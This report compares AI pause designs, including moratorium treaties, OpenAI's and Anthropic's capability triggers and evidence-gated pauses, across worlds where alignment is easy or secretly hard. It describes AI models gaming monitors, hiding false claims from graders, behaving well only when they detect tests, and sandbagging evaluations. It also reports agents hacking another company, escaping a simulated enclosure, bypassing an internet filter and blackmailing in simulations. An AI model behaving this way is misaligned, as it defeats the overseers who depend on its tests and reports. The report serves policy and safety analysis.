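# Comparing AI pause designs when alignment may be easy or secretly hard

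## Alignment difficulty, how it can stay hidden, and three kinds of pause

A pause in AI development is a halt to some part of the work that produces more capable AI systems. Pause proposals focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which are built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Supporters fear that these systems will escape human control, while opponents fear that a pause would delay benefits by years or that a rival would keep going. Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which current evidence does not settle.

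### Frontier AI and loss of control

A company trains a frontier model with a program that adjusts billions of numbers in a network until the outputs score well, first on predicting text and later on tasks the developer sets. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can reliably work out the model's goals from those numbers.

The main input to AI development is computing power, or compute. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, a frontier company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (training stronger models and finding better methods) and safety research. Capability research is unusual because its product can do some of the work. A model that writes good software speeds up the research behind its successor. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls one milestone on this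 path the Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. In the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, team members' median dates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. In its worked example, full-speed development needs another year and a half to reach AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many pause proposals target that period.

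Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Developers correct today's systems by judging their behavior, which is harder when the system is more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this with chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. Developers supervising a system more competent than themselves are in the novice's position.

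The catastrophe at issue is loss of control, in which an AI system with unintended goals and enough ability to resist correction gains power that people cannot take back. It is hard to define exactly when this has happened. The AI Futures Project lists early markers, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. Late markers are unmistakable but may appear well after governments have lost the power to intervene, so the group leans towards the early ones, though it admits they are vague. The choice of marker affects every probability quoted below, because a takeover need not kill everyone.

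Formal models express the risk as a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over time gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, the hazard stays at 0.01 a month, so *H* reaches 0.12 after twelve months and the chance of catastrophe is about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or roughly 0.077 a month if spread evenly over eighteen months. The hazard would more plausibly be concentrated towards the end, when the models are strongest.

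Gan, following earlier work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, uses "state hazard" for the part of the hazard that comes from operating a model of a given capability. It accrues every month the model runs. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the frontier moves, regardless of speed. Halting training removes step hazard for as long as the halt lasts, but state hazard continues to accrue because existing models keep running.

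### What a pause can stop

A halt can apply to training, to a company's internal use of its models, or to public release.

Stopping training prevents stronger models from being built but lets customers keep using the current ones. The AI Futures Project suggests that one simple way to enforce this is to require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training. It concedes that companies could still generate data for later training, and that human researchers would still find ways to run models more efficiently.

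A limit on internal use slows the feedback loop. Companies can use a model for AI research before releasing it to the public, so a rule might limit internal use to models that finished training at least nine months earlier (the AI Futures Project's figure). The limit also delays the point at which a model can sabotage safety research or train its successor to serve the model's own goals.

Stopping release keeps a finished model away from the public. This helps considerably against misuse by outsiders but less against loss of control, since a model with unintended goals can already act on them inside the company that built it. Even so, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment. The reasoning is that safety work is most productive in this last stretch,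 when researchers can study the actual system.

Proposals also differ in what starts and ends the halt, and three designs cover most of the ground.

- An unconditional moratorium starts at a set date and does not depend on what any model can do or on any safety test. The treaty of unlimited duration that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose, which Bostrom takes as his opening example, belongs here.
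- A capability-triggered halt starts when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to automate AI research. It responds to what a model could do, so it can stop a model that is in fact perfectly safe.
- An evidence-gated pause holds until the developer produces stated evidence of safety, often in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can be no better than the tests behind that evidence.

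Every pause design needs an exit condition, which specifies what must be true for the pause to end. The same terms apply to a treaty between states, a national law, and a pause that a company imposes on itself, as some AI companies did in 2026.

### Difficulty is three quantities

At least three aspects of alignment difficulty matter for judging a pause, and they can vary independently, so a single scale from "easy" to "hard" is not enough.

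The launch risk is the chance of catastrophe if developers built and launched highly advanced AI with today's safety methods. It differs from the risk of the models already on sale, which could be small even if the launch risk were enormous.

Then there is the rate at which research lowers that risk. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and research halves it every year. A one-year pause brings it down to 10 percent and a two-year pause to 5. Now suppose that halving takes ten years. The one-year pause brings 20 percent down to about 18.7, and the two-year pause to about 17.4. The starting danger is identical and the case for a short pause is hardly recognisable. The relation is not a straight line, either. In Bostrom's model, which counts only the interests of people alive now, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour launching sooner. With fast progress the risk is soon gone,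 and with slow progress waiting buys little. The longest delays come in between, at rates slow enough that improvement takes years and fast enough that the years are worth spending. (If the initial risk is extreme and research achieves nothing, the model's answer is never to launch.)

The remaining quantity is how well tests reveal the danger. This depends on the pass rate, the probability that a system passes a safety test, which has to be stated separately for the case where alignment is easy and the case where it is hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts 25 percent on alignment being hard, and a new model passes its tests. If systems pass 95 percent of the time when alignment is easy and 20 percent of the time when it is hard, the developer should now put less than 7 percent on alignment being hard. If the pass rate when alignment is hard is instead 90 percent, the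 same result should lower the developer's estimate only from 25 percent to 24.

Anthropic drew a related line inside its own research programme, between techniques that make systems safer and techniques that identify how safe they are. Success at one need not bring success at the other. Combining the three quantities gives five worlds worth keeping apart:

| World | Launch risk with today's methods | What more research does to the risk | What tests show |
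|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Little left to remove | Systems pass, and an unsafe one would fail |
| Easy to achieve, hard to prove | Low | Little left to remove | Systems pass, but an unsafe one might pass too |
| Openly hard | High | Lowers it, fast or slowly | Systems fail while there is time to act |
| Secretly hard but solvable | High | Lowers it substantially within a feasible pause | Systems pass until late |
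| Secretly hard and resistant to research | High | Barely lowers it within a feasible pause | Systems pass until late |

"Late" here means at a level of capability where a failure may be impossible to undo. The real situation could fall between two rows.

In four of the five worlds, a developer today would see systems pass their tests. In the "hard to prove" world, which is easy to overlook, the technical problem is nearly solved, but the developer has no stronger evidence of this than a developer in a secretly hard world would. This causes much of the difficulty in designing a pause, because a rule that waits for proof would hold up safe technology there, possibly for a very long time. The two secretly hard worlds look the same from outside but call for different responses. Extra months of research are very valuable in one of them, but in the other they postpone the catastrophe without making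 it much less likely, unless the halt is very long or research finds a new approach.

### How difficulty stays hidden

In the simplest case, alignment difficulty can stay hidden without any deceit. Suppose a company trains a model to keep an online service running, and scores it by the uptime that a monitoring program reports. The training fits two different goals equally well, keeping the service up or keeping the reported number up. As long as the model cannot alter the monitor, it can get a good score only by providing good service, so it passes every test honestly. The two goals lead to different behavior only when a later model has the skill and access to edit the monitor. Earlier tests could not have distinguished them, however many the model passed, because it could not edit the monitor during those tests. The more worrying case has human oversight in place of the monitor. Anthropic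 made the general point in 2023, when it wrote that some problems might appear only once systems understand their place in the world, can deceive people successfully, or can devise strategies that humans do not understand.

As a partial remedy, testers can stage the occasion, for instance by giving a weaker model a fake monitor that it can edit. This works as long as the weaker model has the relevant tendency and treats the staged situation as real.

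An openly hard alignment problem can also become a secretly hard one through the developer's own repairs, even if each repair looked reasonable at the time. Suppose tests catch a model claiming to have finished work it never did, and the developer trains it further with a penalty whenever a grader catches a false claim. The model may stop making false claims, or it may keep making them only where graders don't notice. Training favours neither outcome, because the score depends on what the grader catches, and the model passes the original test either way. Penalising suspicious passages in a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, carries the same risk. The passages will disappear, but the intention behind them may remain. The AI Futures Project counts leaving the chain of thought out of training among the safer but more expensive ways to build AI, and it wants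 companies to disclose whether they applied training pressure that makes models appear safer than they are.

The third route requires a more sophisticated model, one that can tell tests from real work by cues such as toy data, an implausible story or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. It has also learned, from training or by its own reasoning, that developers correct misconduct they see in tests. It then behaves well when it detects a test and follows its other goals when it does not. Researchers have started to measure how often current models recognise tests. A world counts as secretly hard if a difference between tested and untested behaviour raises the pass rate of dangerous systems without making any of them safer.

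Capability tests have a similar but milder weakness. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of AI research skill to avoid stricter limits, a practice known as sandbagging. It thinks testers could probably detect this by training the model a little further on the tested tasks, which tends to bring a suppressed skill back. A hidden goal is harder to bring out because testers do not know which task would reveal it. This gives rules based on capability an advantage over rules based on safety evidence.

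There is evidence that misaligned behaviour leaves some trace at today's level of capability. Anthropic's researchers have seen deception in stress tests and blackmail in simulated settings, according to the Financial Express's *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and in one recent experiment a model broke out of a simulated enclosure and stole credentials. Outside the laboratory, several hundred OpenAI agents hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These episodes do less to show which of the table's worlds we are in, because developers would find such faults in both. Training would remove the faults for good in an easy world, but only the visible part of them in a secretly hard one.

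### Anthropic's three scenarios

In March 2023, Anthropic made the best-known earlier attempt to divide up the possibilities. It split a spectrum of alignment difficulty, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. (Anthropic had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a model's answers, and Constitutional AI, where a model criticises its own answers against written principles.) In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can avert it. In the pessimistic scenario, the alignment problem is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced systems. Anthropic did not assign probabilities to the three scenarios.

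This division sorts worlds by how solvable the problem is. Anthropic also remarked that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Since signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, it said, developers should act as though they may be in one until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. For a "near-pessimistic" case, it proposed directing collective effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. Anthropic, a leading developer, thus set out the reasoning for an evidence-gated pause several years before the present debate, but it did not say what evidence would be sufficient.

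More recent statements from inside Anthropic come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote in September 2026 that the field still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and that it was unclear whether current work would produce one, though he called the risk from available models low. The Financial Express notes that he was giving a personal view. His view is hard to reconcile with the optimistic scenario as the company defined it, in which the techniques of 2023 were already nearly enough, but it leaves the other two scenarios open. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sounds more hopeful about the rate of progress. Gan summarises his 2026 argument for slowing down as follows: today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and slower capability gains could allow another year or two for alignment, interpretability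 (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. This argument fits the intermediate scenario, because an extra year or two would not help if the problem were unsolvable.

### How far the risk estimates spread

Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1 percent to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

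The most important figure in recent models of pausing is the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if the year and a half after the Automated Coder goes by at full speed. The group supposes that a regime of safety cases could cut this to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. It says that it is highly uncertain and gives the numbers "for the sake of example", so the 75 percent should be read as an illustration when later work cites it. Gan fits his model to these numbers and openly presents this as a scenario.

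Samotsvety (2022), a group of experienced forecasters, estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI will take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe comes first. They put the chance of transformative AI by then at 81 percent. If a takeover requires transformative AI, these figures imply a risk of roughly 31 percent once the technology exists. The forecast was made in September 2022, before most of the systems that people now argue about.

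AI researchers as a group are less worried, though the gap is smaller than one might expect. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. In its 2023 survey, the median probability given to outcomes on the scale of human extinction was 5 percent, or 10 percent on one version of the question, according to its *FAQ*. The next survey, sent out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, found a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

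The doubling of the median probably overstates the change in opinion. In the 2023 data, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording. In the later round, 51 percent did. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10 percent. The spread of answers is more informative than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that the answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1, 10 and 25 percent, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

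The survey has known weaknesses. Portfolio reports that about 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and that staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea. AI Impacts answers that four differently worded questions gave similar results. That is a fair reply to worries about any one phrasing, but it does not quite answer Dietterich's objection, since all four questions concern extinction or something like it.

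Estimates are lower when the question is about deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. "Rapid" means that AI systems match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Both figures exclude takeovers that kill fewer than a tenth of humanity, and they may include other disasters, such as a plague that terrorists designed with an AI's help.

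People close to the technology tend to give higher figures over shorter periods. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of the field, called 10 percent in a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as the International Business Times reports in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50 percent, with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but warned of a "meaningful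 risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. These people chose to speak up, so they are not a random sample, but some of them have thought about the problem for longer than most survey respondents, and their estimates should not be dismissed.

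Averaging all these forecasts would be a mistake, particularly for pause design, because they rest on different assumptions about regulation and pauses. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent and Williams's 70 percent are estimates for a world that does not slow down. Most of the other figures are estimates for the future the forecaster expects, including any regulation and pauses. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists wrote that warning events would probably trigger protective rules before a catastrophe reached their threshold. A low forecast of that kind may rest on the belief that governments will act, so a government that cites it as a reason not to act has misread it.

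The estimates also bear almost entirely on the first of the three quantities, and there is little evidence on how fast research lowers the risk. Gan states that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. His model needs a value, so he derives one from the AI Futures Project's judgments. He finds that with all of a company's compute in safety research, the hazard at a given capability halves every 2.9 months. That number follows from the 75 and 40 percent that the group offered as examples, not from a measurement. If the true halving time were three years, the same model would imply a very different waiting time.

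## Stating the rule: moratoria and capability-triggered halts

The name "AI pause" covers proposals to stop a few training runs for half a year and proposals to close a field of research for decades. Five blanks are enough to describe any of them:

- the trigger, which is the date, measurement or event that starts the pause;
- the scope, which is the set of activities that stop and the developers who must stop them;
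- the interim work, which is what researchers and computers do until the pause ends;
- the length, if the rule sets one;
- the exit condition, as defined earlier.

A pause's length is separate from its exit condition, though the two are easily confused. A six-month limit ends a pause even if nobody has learned anything, while a pause with an exit condition but no time limit can go on forever. Drafters tend to say least about the work to be done during the pause, but a pause without useful safety research leaves the risk at launch unchanged.

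### Moratoria, from six months to no limit

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, made pausing AI a public issue with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The more than 31,000 signatories called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The labs carried on training, and the letter now matters mostly because later drafters tried to improve on it.

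The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes a narrow pause that would let other AI research continue and existing products stay on the market. During the six months, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter did not make finished protocols a condition for resuming, so a lab that had produced none could have gone back to training after six months without breaking the terms.

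Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in 2025 with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives the text of a ban and appears on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) develop a similar scheme in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. PauseAI, a campaign group, has published several versions of its own proposal, the first considered here being PauseAI (2024). All of these moratoria start when the parties adopt them, whatever current models can do, but their other terms differ.

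| Proposal | What stops | What continues | Length | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Safety protocols, other research, existing products | At least six months | None beyond the clock |
| If Anyone Builds It treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, further training of a finished model above 10²³, research that makes AI more capable or efficient | Smaller runs (reported in advance from 10²² up), existing models, exemptions for safety evaluations, medicine and self-driving cars | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | None stated |
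| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, research that advances towards superintelligence | Smaller runs (with approval from 10²² up), existing models, narrow applications | Potentially decades | Suggestions only, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems |
| PauseAI | Training of general models above 10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ operations or a stated level of ability | Narrow AI, training runs that an international agency approves | Indeterminate | Safety that developers can guarantee, under democratic control |

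The operations in the table are single arithmetic steps, usually called FLOP, and their total is the standard measure of how much computing went into a model. The limit of 10²⁴ is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much and gpt-oss-120B about five times, and anyone can download either model. A treaty on these terms would therefore stop companies from training new models even at a scale that is already common. Companies could keep using their existing models, but under the *If Anyone Builds It* text any further training of them counts against the lower limit of 10²³. Scher and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous ability, and that setting the limit too high could be an unrecoverable mistake.

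The moratorium bans research because its limit on computing is fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. After five years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today, or 243 times the limit. A moratorium that banned only large runs would therefore weaken every year. Regulators could lower the limit to keep pace, but they would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

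Neither text relies only on counting operations. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, an international agency could halt a smaller training run if monitoring found worrying abilities, and could test permitted models to decide whether to move the thresholds. The treaty therefore includes a capability trigger for cases its main limit doesn't cover.

How a moratorium would end is much less clear. Scher and colleagues list conditions that "may" justify lifting the restrictions: a record of solved alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build the technology carefully. They leave the details open. The United States and China would have the main say at first, because MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council that initially consists of those two countries and acts by unanimous consent. Either could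 block a relaxation, even for reasons unrelated to safety.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* gives two different conditions for ending a pause. It first rejects the six months proposed in the 2023 letter and calls for a pause until there is broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. A few paragraphs later, it says the pause should last until "provably safe" AI becomes possible. The difference matters most if alignment is easy to achieve but hard to prove, because experts might then reach a consensus within years, while a proof might never come.

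Later versions also changed the threshold. PauseAI (2025) replaced "expected to exceed GPT-4" with a predicted score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The new threshold is easier to check, though developers still have to predict the score before they train the model. The April 2026 text adds a political veto. According to PauseAI (2026), a large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe, so resolving the technical question of safety would not be enough to end the pause. The coalition might object, for instance, to the values the developers had given the system.

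Other proposals would also end a pause when a condition is met rather than on a set date. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which has about 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for reviewing models, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Congress could meet that condition in any of the five worlds, including those where alignment is secretly hard. Whether the regulator would then catch a hidden danger depends on its tests.

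An unconditional start is strong because it relies on no test, so a model that behaves well only when it detects a test cannot delay the halt. Such a model might still cause the halt to end early if the exit condition depends on how models behave.

### What the companies promised

Capability-triggered halts exist mostly as company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release against severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

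The Critical thresholds are demanding. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. In AI research, a model must either match a superhuman research scientist or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

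OpenAI's instruction for every Critical threshold is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The trigger is clear enough, but the scope is vaguer, because "further development" could mean work on the model in question or on every model as strong. The instruction also doesn't say how long the halt should last. Ending it depends on OpenAI's own work in writing a standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process.

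Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own precautions. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a binary trigger, since the company would stop at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

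Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them, because a cautious company that falls behind does not improve safety. GovAI adds that Anthropic kept all its existing precautions. It turned some of the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and it now publishes Risk Reports, which assess overall risk, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals. This structure remained in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

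The person who led the rewrite, after pushing for it for about a year, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily take the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally under some conditions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now trust no lab's safety commitments. Both descriptions can be accurate, since readers took the text as a promise because its wording supported that reading, and Anthropic abandoned it before any model had seriously tested it.

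### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's rule faced a test on 7 August 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model later sold as GPT-6 Astra. The evaluations behind the announcement were only days old. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High.

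OpenAI introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. This was narrower than a halt to further development. One could argue that it still followed the framework, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than finding that the model is at the threshold, or because the new controls were the Critical standard that the framework called for. But these arguments show how much discretion the exit condition left to the company, since a halt that ends when the company has specified its safeguards can end almost as soon as it starts.

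OpenAI had already stopped some work for a different reason. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let jobs resume one at a time as it judged them safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

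This second round shows what to do during a pause better than any of the moratorium texts. Staff attacked their own research environments to find weaknesses and extended automated monitoring to more of the training process. The monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it covered. Staff moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first so that it could restart before the rest. Before going ahead with the large run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and evaluations, which is already an evidence gate. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it restarted the run on 28 August, and on 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level.

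OpenAI named both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, so the August pauses were only partly capability-triggered. An incident can also trigger a pause, and OpenAI's next one was closer to that type. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. It reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that nobody outside the company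 can check.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also rewriting the rule itself, the Preparedness Framework, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI has a good reason to revise the thresholds, since the people who wrote them had never seen such a model, but it is revising them just as they start to restrict what it can do.

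### The same abilities trip the trigger in both worlds

OpenAI had good reason to tighten its controls after Astra's result on 7 August, though the result was almost no evidence about how hard alignment is.

In an easy world, a model that can break into well-defended systems on its own does so only when its developers ask. In a secretly hard world, it has its own goals and would use the same skill to pursue them once it saw a safe opportunity. Evaluators measure whether the model can do the task, and it can in both worlds, so the trigger trips in both. If a developer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that alignment is secretly hard, and the evaluation detects the ability 90 percent of the time in either world, the developer's estimate should still be 25 percent after the trigger trips, because the two detection rates cancel out. A safety test can change the estimate only because its pass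 rates differ between the two worlds.

A capability trigger determines when to stop. This is useful because halting shortly before models become dangerous avoids stopping harmless ones and focuses safety work where the hazard is likely to be highest. But the trigger does not determine how long the halt should last. A model does not become less capable while its developers wait, so the halt needs a separate exit condition, such as a time limit, evidence of alignment, or controls that would contain the model even if it were misaligned.

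OpenAI's framework relies on controls, which is attractive to a developer who doesn't know whether alignment is easy or secretly hard. If the controls hold, the developer can continue safely in either case. But cyber ability is what a model would need to defeat them. OpenAI warns in the framework that a model with High cyber ability that can also act for long periods without direction might get past its sandboxes and monitoring. If that happened, the company could lose track of every other risk too. So even if the controls would contain Astra, they may not contain its successor.

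Drafters could tie the trigger to risk instead of capability. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which development would pause if AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, judged the risks unacceptable, including the risk of losing control. The institutes would consider evidence about how models behave, so in principle they would trigger a pause more often if alignment were hard than if it were easy. If alignment were secretly hard, though, they would see the same reassuring test results as everyone else.

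An incident, such as an agent attacking another company, shows what a model will do as well as what it can do, so incidents should be more common where alignment is hard. Incident triggers are therefore most useful when alignment is openly hard. If it is secretly hard, there may be few incidents until late. The count also depends on how closely a developer monitors its models, so better monitoring may find more incidents even as the models get safer.

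### Hidden ability, and danger before the test

The claim that detection rates cancel assumes that models try equally hard on the evaluation in both worlds, but a misaligned model might sandbag, as described earlier. Suppose evaluators detect the ability 90 percent of the time in an easy world but only 60 percent of the time in a secretly hard one, because some models hide it. A tripped trigger is then evidence of an easy world, and a developer who started with a 25 percent estimate of a secretly hard world should lower it to about 18 percent. If a model has the ability but does not trip the trigger, the chance of a secretly hard world is about 57 percent. The developer cannot act on this figure, because a model that hides the ability looks just like one that lacks it. Sandbagging would therefore let more dangerous models avoid a halt and increase the share of halts that fall on aligned models.

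OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a problem still under research and proposes two responses. Evaluators can find a way to draw out the hidden ability, or they can use a conservative upper bound on what the model might be able to do. With an upper bound, a model gains nothing by hiding an ability, because it triggers a halt unless OpenAI can show that the ability is absent. But if alignment is easy, harmless models would trigger halts more often. Setting the bound also requires a rough estimate of how much a model could be holding back, which gets harder to judge as models improve.

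The other exception is a model that does harm before anyone has measured it. Developers usually evaluate a model during or after training, so a capability trigger normally trips only once a dangerous system exists. Scher and colleagues consider this the decisive weakness. Once such a model has been trained, a ban on training is no longer enough. Regulators would also have to control who runs the model, which takes far more intrusive measures. A limit on computing power avoids the problem because it applies before training begins.

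Evaluating a model can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in came out of internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra was not involved. The break-in damaged another company before OpenAI had said that any model might be at the Critical level, the threshold that would have required a halt. The damage was far below the catastrophe that the threshold is meant to prevent, so it does not prove that the threshold was too high. But the break-in weakens the assumption that a developer can always test a model safely and then decide whether to stop.

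### The 2023 argument for conditional pauses

In 2023, people who worried about AI risk were already arguing over which of the two designs to demand. The case for a conditional pause assumed a rule that set a low capability threshold for halting and required evidence before restarting. One suggested threshold was a model completing ten of the twelve tasks in a suite that tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive without help.

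Most of the case for a conditional rule was about timing and politics. A later pause would give researchers stronger models to study. It might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make the public more willing to wait. In the meantime, society would gain experience with misuse and other problems that are hard to foresee. Many people who would reject a ban on anything above GPT-4 could accept that nobody should build a system that tests show to be very dangerous. A conditional rule would also be easier to adopt because no company would have to give up anything it is doing now.

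Supporters of a conditional pause granted that an unconditional one is simpler to explain and harder to game, and that a conditional one might start too late. But they thought a low enough trigger would make a late start very unlikely. To avoid triggering the pause, a model would have to fool its evaluators or escape during testing before it could pass a fairly modest set of tasks, and they expected either to require superhuman skill. The July break-in gives reason to be less confident of this, although the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's control. However, a trigger as low as the one proposed in 2023 might have tripped long before July, whereas the threshold that failed to give warning was a company's and much higher.

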